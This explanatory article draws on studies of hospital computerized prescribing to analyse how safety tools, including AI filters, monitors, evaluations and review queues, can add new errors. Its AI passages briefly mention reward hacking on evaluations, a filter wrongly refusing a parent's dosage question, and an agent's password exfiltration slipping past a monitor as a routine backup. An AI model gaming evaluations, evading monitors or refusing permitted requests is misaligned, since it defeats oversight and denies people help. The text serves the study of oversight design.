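# When AI oversight tools create new errors: what computerized prescribing shows about monitors, filters and review

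## What is a facilitated error, and where could one arise in AI oversight?

A facilitated error is a mistake that a safety tool causes or makes more likely. A typical case comes from hospitals, where doctors order drugs through software. A doctor means to order a blood thinner for one patient on a list but clicks the name in the next row, so the order goes into the wrong patient's record. Because the order is complete and legible and the dose is ordinary, the pharmacist may well send the drug to the ward. Doctors made slips on paper too, but the screen contributes to this one. Wears (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of CPOE*, lists entries that sit too close together among the flaws that lead users to click a row beside the one they intended. One respondent in a national survey of Swiss physicians, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, described a similar slip. The physician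 searched for a patient and clicked on the name, and only later noticed that the previous patient's record was still open.

Hospitals bought this software largely to make prescribing safer. Companies that build AI systems now use safety tools too. They test models before release, filter inputs and outputs, run software that monitors models as they work, and ask people to approve or review what the models do. Like the prescribing software, these tools have thresholds, warnings, blocks and lists, and medicine has a few decades' more experience studying how such features affect the people who use them.

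### Computerized prescribing

Computerized prescribing means entering drug orders into software instead of writing them on paper. The medical literature calls it CPOE, for computerized physician (or provider) order entry. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website, divides the path of a drug into four steps. A clinician orders it, someone in the pharmacy reads and transcribes the order, a pharmacist checks and dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. The software mainly affects the first two steps. A typed order goes straight to the pharmacy, and nobody has to decipher handwriting.

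A basic prescribing system, as Kaushal and Bates (2001) describe it in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, accepts only typed orders in a standard and complete format, so it rejects an antibiotic order that omits how the patient should take the drug. Most systems add decision support. The simplest kind fills in a default dose or frequency, which the doctor can change. More elaborate versions compare the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and laboratory results, and warn a doctor who is about to prescribe a kidney-damaging drug to someone whose kidneys are already failing. Some also prompt for things the doctor has left out, such as glucose checks after an order for insulin.

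Doctors can usually dismiss a warning and go ahead, which is called an alert override. Some systems instead use a hard stop, a block that the user cannot simply click past. Staff who find a warning or hard stop in their way may use a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the work done that skips the safeguard, such as typing a drug into a comment field where no check runs.

Hospitals had strong reasons to adopt computerized prescribing. Kaushal and Bates cited an estimate that drug injuries hurt or killed more than 770,000 people a year in US hospitals, and wrote that about half of medication errors occurred at the ordering step, where software could most easily help. The Leapfrog Group, a consortium of large companies, made computerized prescribing one of its first recommendations to hospitals. Uptake was still slow. In a survey of pharmacy directors from around that time, 13% of hospitals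 had an electronic system for medication orders. The HITECH Act of 2009 and its accompanying federal program sped up adoption, and according to PSNet most US hospitals and outpatient practices now use some form of the software.

Kaushal and Bates foresaw some of these problems. In their chapter, they warned that a faulty default could lead doctors to prescribe the wrong dose. They also described a doctor who leaves the terminal, comes back and opens the wrong record from a list. They asked designers to set warning thresholds so that doctors would not be overwhelmed by false alarms, which are flags on harmless orders.

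### Prevented, missed and added errors

When a hospital installs such a system, some medication errors disappear, others continue, and new ones appear. Pharmacists no longer misread handwritten drug names. A nurse may still take a correctly ordered drug to the wrong bed. The ordering software missed that error but did not cause it, and it could also have happened with paper orders. The software adds an error when a prescriber places an order for the neighboring patient because two names sit a few millimeters apart. Only these added errors are facilitated errors. The term echoes a 2005 paper in which Koppel and colleagues examined the role of prescribing software in "facilitating medication errors".

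Missed and added errors are easy to confuse because their incident reports look much the same, with a safeguard in place and something going wrong anyway. Telling them apart requires a comparison with what would have happened without the tool, which one incident seldom shows. Kaushal and Bates themselves likened opening the wrong electronic record to writing in the wrong paper chart, so wrong-patient orders are older than computers. Calling these orders facilitated means claiming that a given screen produces more of them than paper or a better screen would.

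The cause of an error can lie far from the screen, as in a case that Wears discusses. A woman with cancer and failing kidneys needed a CT scan. Her doctors wanted her to drink a contrast agent, which makes organs show up on the image, but decided against injecting any because it might damage her kidneys further. An intern new to the hospital's software found a long list of similar options and picked "CT Abdomen and Pelvis with contrast", assuming that she would have to order the oral agent separately. The option included both oral and injected contrast. The patient received the injection, and her kidney function worsened over the following days.

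The label was confusing, and Wears thinks a better list would have helped, but puts more weight on the loss of an informal check. Before the software, a doctor's order passed through nurses and unit clerks, who filled in its gaps and put it into the hospital's technical language. An experienced nurse with a vague request for a scan would have known to ask which contrast the doctor wanted. The software's designers had pictured doctors entering fully specified orders for other departments to carry out, and they left no place for that question. If the nurse would have caught the error, the software left the patient worse off, so the error counts as one the software added rather than one it only missed. A safety tool can therefore add errors even if its interface is well designed, by displacing a check that nobody had written down. It can also add errors if people check less because the tool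 is there, a tendency known as automation bias.

Health informatics has a wider term, technology-induced error, which covers errors from any hospital system, even one for billing, whereas a facilitated error comes from a tool whose purpose is safety. *A Methodology for Validating Safety Heuristics Using Clinical Simulations* defines technology-induced errors as arising from a technology's design, from how an organization installs and customizes it, and from the new working habits that develop around it. All three sources also matter for facilitated errors.

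A tool that adds errors can still be a good tool. If it prevents a hundred mistakes and adds ten that are no more serious, patients are better off with it. The ten are still worth finding, because the designer can often change what causes them. Deliberate attacks on a safeguard are a separate matter, because someone who tricks a filter has exposed an error that the filter misses.

### The stages of AI oversight

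Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they judge that a risk calls for it. They measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. In their scheme, different people do this work on different timescales. A radiologist corrects one AI-written report on the spot, a developer studies many outputs and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. They also observe that oversight "itself can introduce inaccuracies and biases". An oversight pipeline is the whole chain of tools and people that test, watch, block and review what an AI system does. It also includes stages where no person looks at the individual case.

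Oversight begins before the model is trained, when a data filter removes dangerous material, such as instructions for making a toxin, from the training text. The filter may match keywords, or it may use a classifier, a small model that scores each document, and drop every document that scores above a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold and perhaps read a sample. Nobody reads most of the discarded text, and the model is trained on what remains.

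The next stage is evaluation, which tests the trained model's abilities or behavior, usually before release. One evaluation might measure whether the model can break into a computer network, and another whether it will lie to a user when lying would help it finish a task. The people who decide about release may use the results to ship the model, delay it or add safeguards, so they need the score to reflect the ability or behavior being tested. But a model can earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

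After release, a second kind of filter automatically checks users' requests and the model's answers within moments. A block is a hard stop for the user, who gets a refusal or a cut-off answer, often with no explanation and no one to appeal to.

Many models now also work as agents that run commands, edit files and use websites. A harmful result can come from a long series of steps that each look harmless, so developers add a monitor, software that reads the agent's actions and flags suspect cases. The monitor is often an AI model itself. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. A flag pauses the agent automatically or alerts a member of staff, depending on the setup. How many flags are false alarms depends partly on the base rate, the proportion of checked cases that involve real misconduct.

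When an agent shows a permission prompt, it stops before an action, such as deleting a folder, until the person using it clicks "approve". That person is in the middle of other work and may know less about the command than the agent does. The human review queue is handled by people whose job is to review flags from filters and monitors, along with users' complaints. They can dismiss a case, pass it to a specialist or suspend an account. Their verdicts can also be used to retrain the filters and monitors, so a reviewer's mistake may lead to further mistakes by those tools.

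The distinction between prevented, missed and added errors applies at every stage. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Stage | Error it prevents | Error it misses | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | The model learns a toxin recipe from a web page | The recipe survives in a language the filter handles badly | The filter discards a toxicology textbook, and the model later misinforms a doctor about poisoning |
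| Evaluation | The developer releases a model with a dangerous skill | No test covers the skill | A reassuring score persuades managers to drop a precaution they would have kept |
| Request and output filter | A user obtains working malware | A harmful request in bland wording gets through | A parent who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child gets a refusal |
| Monitor | An agent sends customers' passwords to an outside server | The transfer looks like a routine backup | A false alarm halts the agent halfway through a database update and leaves the records inconsistent |
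| Permission prompt | An agent deletes the wrong folder | The user reads the request with care and still approves a bad deletion | The user approves the deletion with a click meant for the previous prompt |
| Review queue | An abusive account stays open | The reviewer judges an abusive account harmless | A reviewer with two cases open suspends the wrong account |

The reviewer with two cases open has made the same slip as the doctor with the patient list. The refusal to the parent is different because the tool acts alone, so no person makes a slip.

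### Bainbridge and Perrow on the hazards of safeguards

The idea that safety equipment can create new hazards is older than either kind of software. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and left the operator to watch for trouble. Bainbridge noted that even a well-motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. So engineers add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

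Bainbridge argues that if a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. In her words, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." A reviewer is in much the same position when an AI monitor reads more of an agent's work than any person could, and the reviewer must decide whether to believe the monitor's flags.

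Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traced the problem to the structure of the system. Some systems are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody fully foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in such systems a few small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. He also argued that extra warnings and backups can cause new kinds of accident because they add to the complexity. He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which much of a reactor core melted after four failures combined, each easy to handle alone. According to his later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, one of the four was the failure of a newly installed safety device.

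High reliability theorists disagreed with Perrow, arguing that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level could keep even dangerous systems under control. Perrow himself thought some systems were less prone to accidents than others. A university, for example, is complex but has enough slack that people can find a substitute for an absent teacher. The stages of AI oversight also differ in how much slack they have. Engineers can take weeks to examine what a data filter removed and restore some of it before training starts, but they have no such time when a monitor can stop an agent mid-task.

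## What did computerized prescribing fix, and what did it break?

By the early 2000s, researchers had credited computerized prescribing with cutting medication errors by 17% to 81%, but they had mostly looked at the errors it eliminated. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) looked for errors that the software helped produce. The paper appeared in *JAMA* and drew objections within weeks. Later researchers counted both kinds of error on the same wards, which gives a partial picture of the software's net effect.

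### Koppel's study of one hospital

The researchers studied a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia that had used a prescribing system called TDS since 1997. Most of its screens were monochrome, with an interface older than Windows. Koppel, a sociologist, started with open-ended interviews about stress and prescribing mistakes, and had not expected the software to come up as a cause. The team held 32 one-on-one interviews and five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and watched pharmacists review orders. They then surveyed the hospital's doctors in training. Of those who regularly ordered drugs through the system, 261 (88%) answered.

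The team found 22 ways the software made medication errors more likely. They traced ten to information scattered across the hospital's computers and paper charts, which did not share it. The other twelve arose where the software's rules did not fit the way the hospital worked. For example, a team might decide late in the day that a patient should have a drug "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. If the intern entered the order after midnight, "tomorrow" meant the following day, and the patient waited an extra 24 hours. Orders for drugs outside the hospital's standard list went on a separate part of the screen. One such order, for a drug to prevent organ rejection, never reached the pharmacy, and nobody acted on it for six days.

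Some risks came from accurate displays that doctors misread. The ordering screen listed the unit sizes the pharmacy stocked, so a drug usually given in doses of 20 or 30 mg could appear as 10 mg. A doctor who rarely prescribed the drug could take that for the usual dose, or the smallest effective one, and order a half or a third of what the patient needed. In the three months before the survey, 73% of the house staff had used the display to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug, and 82% had used it to find the range of doses. About two fifths did one or the other at least a few times a week. The survey didn't measure how many wrong doses resulted, and the stocked size must sometimes have been the right dose.

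Stopping a drug was a separate operation from ordering one. To change a drug from every eight hours to every six, a doctor had to enter the new order and then cancel the old one. If the doctor forgot to cancel, both orders stayed active and the patient could get both. The old order was easy to overlook because viewing all of one patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. Of the house staff, 51% said the scattered display had delayed their cancelling a drug by several hours, and 22% said this happened a few times a week or more.

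Some patients missed doses of antibiotics because the renewal reminder was on the paper chart, while doctors now ordered drugs mainly from the electronic one. The hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days at a time, to guard against poor use. On the second day, staff put a sticker on the paper chart to remind the doctor to ask for an extension. The electronic chart had no reminder, so doctors missed the sticker, the approval ran out and the treatment stopped. A doctor who noticed later could not tell whether a colleague had ended it on purpose, so some of these gaps went on indefinitely. Over three months, 83% of the house staff saw a patient miss antibiotics because of a late renewal.

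The software checked orders against patients' allergies, but it showed any warning only after the doctor had placed the order. To heed it, the doctor had to cancel the order and enter another, often with many more orders waiting. The allergy information was also sometimes false. Some doctors ignored the warnings, and house staff told the researchers that the late warnings encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. The pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. But responsibility had moved to them without anyone deciding that it should, and a pharmacist who assumed the doctor had already weighed the warning could let a dangerous order through.

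Several of these problems were common. Across the eight in the published table, 51% to 92% of the house staff had encountered a given problem at least once in three months, and 22% to 55% encountered it a few times a week or more. The table does not support the abstract's claim that three quarters of the house staff observed each risk weekly or more often.

### What survived the criticism

Objections came quickly, partly because people feared that hospitals would use the paper as a reason to delay buying software. As Chin (2005) reported in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*, the vendor, Eclipsys, complained that the researchers had studied a first-generation system in a single hospital. Eclipsys no longer sold that system, TDS, which had origins in the late 1960s, and the Philadelphia hospital had replaced it in 2004 with a successor that Eclipsys said fixed many of the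 faults. David Classen, a physician at a consulting firm, called TDS an "embryonic early version" of prescribing software. David Bates, whose research had found that computerized prescribing cut medication errors by up to 80%, objected that Koppel's team had not measured whether errors rose or fell.

Koppel conceded that TDS was old and that many newer systems did not have its problems to the same degree, but said they had introduced new kinds of error. At least one of the old kinds also persisted. More than a decade later, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) followed a children's hospital in Australia as it moved from paper to a modern system from a different company, Cerner. Orders that duplicated a drug the child was already getting rose by 82% in the first 70 days, and a year later they were still 48% more common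 than on paper. The study's pharmacists thought the likely reason was that doctors correcting an order typed a new one and forgot to stop the original.

The objection that the study covered only one site also became less persuasive. TDS had once held as much as 60% of the market, though each hospital customized it. Joan Ash, a professor of medical informatics who had studied prescribing software in three countries, told eWEEK, a technology magazine, that her research had led her to many of the same conclusions.

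Bates's objection was harder to answer, and Koppel and colleagues had in effect made it themselves. Their survey asked doctors how likely errors were, and nobody counted injured patients. They acknowledged that many of the errors had also existed with paper prescribing and that comparing the two would take a direct study. They had shown how prescribing software could facilitate errors and that doctors often ran into the conditions for it, but not that patients in Philadelphia suffered more errors, or even more errors of these 22 kinds, than they would have with paper. Bates accepted the more modest conclusion, telling Chin that a new computer system "can create errors as well as reduce their frequency".

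Ash, Marc Berg and Enrico Coiera (2004) had classified such errors the year before, using qualitative research from the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. They separated errors in entering and retrieving information from errors in communication and coordination. A doctor who clicks the wrong row makes the first kind of error, as does one who loses sight of the whole patient while filling in a long structured form. A doctor makes the second kind by entering an urgent order and assuming that the nurse knows about it, when the nurse has not looked at the screen. The cases of the antibiotic stickers and the patient who received injected contrast because no nurse questioned the order also belong to the second kind. A designer can often fix a crowded list, but a better screen will not by itself restore a conversation that the software replaced.

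Their classification did not include frequencies. In *The Unintended Consequences of Health Information Technology Revisited* (2016), the same three researchers wrote that the field had detailed lists of causes but still had only limited data on how often these errors happened and how much harm they did, because most studies relied on incident reports or patients' charts. Incident reports are especially weak on causes. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* could assign a cause to only 31% of the reported errors related to order entry.

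### Counting removed and added errors on the same wards

Measuring the net effect means counting errors before and after a hospital adopts the software, then deciding which of the later ones the software caused. Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) did this at two teaching hospitals in Sydney, in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*. Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed the drug charts for more than 3,000 admissions. At Hospital A, one geriatric ward adopted a Cerner system while three other wards stayed on paper as controls. At Hospital B, a psychiatric ward and a cardiology ward adopted MedChart, but a change of plans left no control ward.

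The pharmacists sorted errors into two classes. Procedural errors were orders that were unclear, incomplete or not in the legally required form. Clinical errors concerned the treatment itself, such as a wrong drug, dose or route. The pharmacists marked an error as system-related if the software's design had contributed to it and another cause, such as a doctor's ignorance of the drug, was unlikely. For example, a doctor might order an inappropriate drug that sits next to the likely choice on a drop-down menu. System-related errors are close to what are called facilitated errors in this subject, but the pharmacists identified them by judging each order, not by comparing it with what the same doctor would have written on paper.

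The table combines the three wards that adopted the software. All figures are errors per admission, calculated from the researchers' published counts. The last column excludes system-related errors.

| Type of error | On paper | With the software | With the software, minus system-related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 3.03 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Clinical | 1.02 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| All prescribing errors | 4.06 | 1.64 | 1.07 |
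| Serious errors of either type | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The software cut procedural errors by 90% on the ward at Hospital A and by 94% at Hospital B. Total errors fell by 57.5% to 66.1% on the three wards that used it, and by 11% to 20% on the control wards, where the drop could have been chance. Advocates of computerized prescribing were right that a form that rejects incomplete orders would prevent procedural errors.

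Clinical errors instead rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission. Without the system-related ones, they would have fallen to 0.83. After adoption, 34.8% of all prescribing errors (358 of 1,029) were system-related, and almost all of those were clinical. Overall, the software removed about five prescribing errors for each one it added, but among clinical errors it added nearly three for each one it removed. An AI developer who judged a filter or monitor by its total error count could similarly miss a rise in one kind of mistake hidden by a large fall in another.

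The pharmacists also rated each error by the harm it did or could have done to the patient. They classed 11 of the 358 system-related errors (3%) as serious, meaning likely at least to prolong the hospital stay or cause lasting damage, compared with about 11% of the other errors made after adoption. Serious errors of all kinds fell by 44% on the wards with the software, compared with a statistically insignificant 17% on the control wards. About two thirds of the drop on the software wards came from procedural errors, which can be serious because an ambiguous order can lead to a dangerous dose. The evidence from these wards suggests that patients were better off with the software, even though it contributed to a third of the errors that remained.

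The systems introduced different errors at the two hospitals. At Hospital B, system-related errors led to the wrong drug strength 0.23 times per admission, compared with 0.03 at Hospital A. At Hospital A, they commonly led to the wrong route, such as an injection instead of a tablet, which almost never happened at Hospital B. Carelessness by doctors alone would probably have produced more similar errors at the two hospitals. Westbrook and colleagues blamed the design of each system and thought that minor changes, such as putting the most common option first on a menu, could prevent many of the errors.

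Errors in the timing of drugs more than doubled on the control wards, from 0.12 to 0.26 per admission, although those wards had no new software. The researchers attributed the rise to a new national paper chart, introduced to make prescribing safer, which asked doctors to write down specific times. Many doctors left them out. A form that requires more information, on paper or on screen, creates more ways to fill it in wrongly.

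### Deaths in children's hospitals

Most prescribing errors do no harm, so fewer errors may not mean fewer injuries or deaths. PSNet summarizes a study of hospitalized children in which computerized prescribing reduced the serious errors that reached patients but not the overall number of drug injuries. Dosing errors did not fall either, despite features meant to prevent them.

Results from Pittsburgh had been much worse. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, tested whether a commercial prescribing system had lowered deaths among children transported to their hospital for specialized care. They compared the 13 months before installation with the five months after. According to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), the unadjusted death rate rose from 2.8% to 6.57%. Carr and First (2014), in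 *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, report a more than threefold increase in risk.

The suggested explanations concerned how the hospital introduced and used the software. Doctors spent more time entering orders and less with their patients. The hospital had also moved drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, which delayed treatment, and had installed the whole system in six days. A few minutes at a terminal could matter more for a child who arrives in critical condition by ambulance or helicopter than for a patient on an ordinary ward.

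Other hospitals had different results. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no association between the same vendor's system and higher mortality in the intensive care unit of a Seattle children's hospital. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) reported that deaths across Stanford's children's hospital fell by about a fifth after it adopted a commercial system. *The Unintended Consequences of Health Information Technology Revisited* notes more generally that identical systems have had different outcomes in different organizations.

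The three studies' results can differ even if every count is correct. The patients were different: children in transit to specialized care, children in one intensive care unit, and everyone in a hospital. Deaths in these groups are so few that a small number of very sick children can change the death rate, and five months is too short to cover all the seasons. Each study's estimate of the software's effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In Pittsburgh, the place where staff kept the drugs also changed, and another hospital might have added a surgical unit or more nurses. Rosenbloom and colleagues, in a 2006 paper in the same journal as Han's, wrote of a "perceived increase in mortality" after changes in process and policy made alongside the software.

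Han and colleagues therefore did not show that prescribing software kills children, and the 20% drop in deaths at Stanford is just as hard to attribute to the software. The Pittsburgh results do make it plausible that a hurried installation can do serious damage. *Lessons from "Unexpected increased mortality after implementation"* (Sittig, Ash and Zhang, 2006) draws on them for advice on how to introduce a system.

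### The first weeks and the first year

One way around the weakness of before-and-after studies is to randomize the order in which wards switch over, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. In the Australian children's hospital, Westbrook and colleagues divided nine wards into eight groups and drew lots for the order. The groups adopted the software one after another over 11 weeks, so during most of the trial some wards used the software while others were still on paper. An unrelated event, such as a flu outbreak, would affect both sets of wards.

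In the first 70 days with the software, the rate of clinical errors was 1.05 times that on paper, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Potentially harmful errors, however, rose by 62% (95% confidence interval 28% to 104%). The hospital had made training compulsory, tested its junior doctors before they could log in, and put support staff on the wards, but doctors and nurses still described unfamiliar screens, delays, and confusion over which orders were on paper and which were in the computer.

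The trial also shows that unadjusted comparisons can mislead. The raw rate of clinical errors was 21% higher with the software than on paper, but nearly all of that increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences in the children's ages, trends over time and differences between wards. For potentially harmful errors, the adjustment raised the increase from about a third to 62%.

A panel of clinicians checked the records for actual harm and found little difference, with 1.45 harmful errors per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 in the first 70 days of computerized prescribing. These rates are based on only 14 and 26 errors. The records would also have missed some harm, because staff had noticed few of the errors and had rarely tested for their effects. These results do not rule out that the bad start hurt some children.

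After a year, clinical errors were 36% lower than they had been on paper, and errors with high-risk drugs were down by a third. No ward was still using paper by then, so this later comparison had no control group. Potentially harmful errors, however, had only returned to about their level on paper (a ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.19). A hospital would have judged the software dangerous if it had stopped measuring after two months, and a clear success if it had measured only total errors after a year.

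This helps explain why results varied among older studies. Han and colleagues measured the first five months, when the software was likely to perform worst because staff were still learning to use it. The Sydney study of adult wards started counting 10 to 28 weeks after each ward adopted the system, and at Hospital B the staff who ran the system had already fixed many problems on other wards.

### Reviews of the evidence

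Reviews that combine many studies mostly favor the software. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled results on medication errors in hospitals and the injuries they cause. Computerized prescribing was associated with about half as many of each as paper prescribing. However, pooling does not fix design flaws in the original studies, and an average across hospitals can hide bad results at a single hospital, like those in Pittsburgh.

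Gates, Hardie and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are electronic medication systems in reducing medication error rates*, were more cautious. Nine of the ten studies of prescribing errors in their review reported a reduction, but the studies calculated error rates with different denominators, so Gates and colleagues decided they could not combine the results into one figure. The denominator matters because if the software makes doctors enter two orders where they used to write one, errors per order can fall while errors per patient stay the same. Twelve studies in the review gave examples of system-related errors, but only five had counted them. Both the benefit and the added errors are real, but the benefit has been measured more often.

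Estimates of the share of prescribing errors that the software introduces vary widely. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 14 studies that put the median at 26% of all prescribing errors in hospitals with the software, and individual studies reported as much as 77%. These percentages need careful reading because the share rises when the software prevents more of the other errors.

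### Do the added errors fade with time?

If facilitated errors came only from unfamiliarity, they would disappear as people learned the system. Raban and colleagues tested this using records from the same Australian children's hospital just after the switch in 2016, one year later, and four years later. Two pharmacists independently judged which of the 1,315 clinical errors with at least moderate potential for harm were technology-related. The researchers could re-enter an order in a test copy of the software to see how the mistake might have happened.

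Technology-related errors fell from 1.49 per 100 orders at the start to 0.87 after a year, a statistically significant drop. After four years the rate was 1.11, which was not significantly different from the starting rate, and Raban and colleagues concluded that these errors persist. That is a fair reading, but the data are also compatible with a lasting improvement. Their interval for the four-year change runs from a 41% fall to an 8% rise, and the last sample came from mid-2020, an unusual time for hospitals.

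Errors that did not come from the technology fell more sharply. Subtracting the technology-related errors from the total leaves about 3.2 potentially harmful errors per 100 orders at the start, 2.5 after one year and 1.5 after four. That is a drop of more than half, while technology-related errors fell by about a quarter. These rates are not adjusted for the kinds of patients, but the gap is large. The technology-related share of the total therefore grew from 31% to 43%, which, quoted alone, could wrongly suggest that the software was getting worse.

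The trend in errors depended on their cause. Mistakes from running paper and computer together, including those made while copying paper charts into the new system, dropped sharply after the first year and stayed low. Wrong menu choices and faulty edits to existing orders also became less common in the first year, then rose slightly, though that rise could be due to chance. Errors from the new way of working were the most frequent kind throughout and did not change significantly. Typically, a doctor ordered a drug without first checking the updated list of what the child was already getting. If two doctors had the same chart open, one might not see the other's latest changes until the screen was refreshed.

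Experience is unlikely to solve that problem completely, because experts can also be looking at an out-of-date screen. Turnover makes it worse, because new junior doctors arrive every year. Raban and colleagues add that the people who maintain hospital software decide what to fix partly from users' requests and incident reports, and neither shows which errors are most frequent. The researchers entered all 428 technology-related orders into the 2021 version of the system and found that its built-in guidance, warnings and blocks should have prevented 140 of them, about a third. Better preset choices accounted for most of those 140, and hard stops for only ten.

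Technology-related errors also appeared more serious at the children's hospital than on the adult wards in Sydney. Only 3% of system-related errors on the adult wards were serious. At the children's hospital, technology-related errors made up 27% of the errors with moderate potential for harm, but 64% of those that could have caused major harm or death. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different definitions and Raban and colleagues left out minor errors. Children are also harder to prescribe for, because doses depend on weight and age and a slip in the calculation can be large. Still, the low figure from the adult wards is not enough to conclude that the errors software adds are generally harmless.

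Koppel told Chin in 2005 that even a good system would need "constant vigilance, constant analysis and constant tweaking". Nearly two decades later, the Australian hospital was still doing this work. It used Raban and colleagues' findings to change several features, including the options on drop-down menus from which doctors had been picking the wrong order.

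## Why do people pick the wrong target or accept the default?

An order in the wrong patient's record looks like any other order, and the doctor who placed it may never find out. When hospitals relied on staff to report these mistakes, the average hospital received about nine reports a year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of patient-safety research. Researchers have since found thousands of these mistakes a year by searching the software's logs, and have used the same searches to test remedies on millions of orders. A wrong default is harder to detect, because a doctor who accepts one without reading it has no reason to go back and correct it.

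### Counting wrong-patient orders

A doctor who realizes that an order has gone into the wrong record will usually cancel it and enter it again for the right patient. The retract-and-reorder measure searches hospital logs for orders that a clinician places, cancels within ten minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next ten.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested the measure by telephoning clinicians soon after it flagged their orders. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The researchers applied the measure to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one clinician in six placed at least one wrong-patient order.

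Phone calls are still the way to check a measure of this type. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) run the search every 30 minutes and call the clinician within six hours, while the memory is fresh. The interviewer asks open questions about what happened and doesn't ask the clinician to admit a mistake. Two other clinicians then classify each event independently and count any they are unsure of as a false alarm. Some false alarms are coincidences, such as when a doctor cancels a duplicate order for one patient and, minutes later, orders the same thing for another.

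The measure finds only near misses. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture errors that reach the patient and cause harm. It also requires the same clinician to cancel and re-enter the order, so it leaves out any mistake that a pharmacist or a supervising doctor corrects. There may be many of those. In one study of medication orders, reviewed in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the ordering errors the researchers identified.

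Spector and colleagues reply that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common, which gives a trial enough events to analyze. That is a good reason to use them, but the count depends on both how often clinicians pick the wrong patient and how often they notice the mistake within ten minutes. A new screen that made them less likely to notice would lower the count and look like an improvement. Randomizing clinicians doesn't solve this, because the screen under test could change how often they notice.

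### Neighboring rows and interruptions

The interviews also changed the explanation for these errors. Early research, based on focus groups and surveys, attributed them to clicking the name next to the intended one. When researchers called clinicians shortly after the event, only 10.6% of wrong-patient orders were slips of that kind, while 80.6% followed an interruption. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a doctor switches to another patient's record to deal with an interruption, stays there by mistake and places the first patient's order in it.

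These percentages come from clinicians' own accounts of errors they had caught, and a slip in choosing from a list might be easier or harder to catch than a slip after an interruption. Still, the gap is large, and other studies in Garrod and colleagues' review also found frequent interruptions. One clinician complained that nurses and other doctors ask questions of anyone they see sitting at a computer. The review also lists patients with similar surnames, similar ages or nearby beds as risks.

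Software may make it easier than paper did to return to the wrong record after an interruption, because opening a record takes one click instead of a walk to the chart rack, and every record has the same layout. None of these studies compared error rates between software and paper, so they don't show how many wrong-patient orders the software added.

### Which remedies worked

In the second part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. The first group had to click once to confirm a box showing the patient's name, sex and age. The second had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. The third ordered as usual. The single click lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing lowered them by 40%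 (29% to 50%). The click may have been less effective because clinicians could do it without knowing who the patient was.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, a hospital's account of its own use of the method, reports that typing took about 6.6 seconds per session. Green and colleagues introduced another check at five New York emergency departments, a confirmation box that stayed open for at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that preventing each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. Physicians spent about two minutes per shift on the check.

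A more obvious remedy was to let doctors open only one record at a time. If doctors lose track of which record they are in when they switch between them, this should prevent the error. A US federal safety guide recommended the limit in 2016, and so did the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, but both relied on expert opinion.

In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether limiting clinicians to one open record reduces wrong-patient errors. At a large New York health system, they randomly assigned 1,669 clinicians to a limit of one open record and 1,687 to a limit of four. Over 18 months and 12.1 million orders, they found no detectable difference in errors between the groups. Clinicians limited to one record made wrong-patient errors in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions, compared with 88.0 for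 those allowed four. The confidence interval runs from 10% lower odds of an error with the one-record limit to 20% higher odds.

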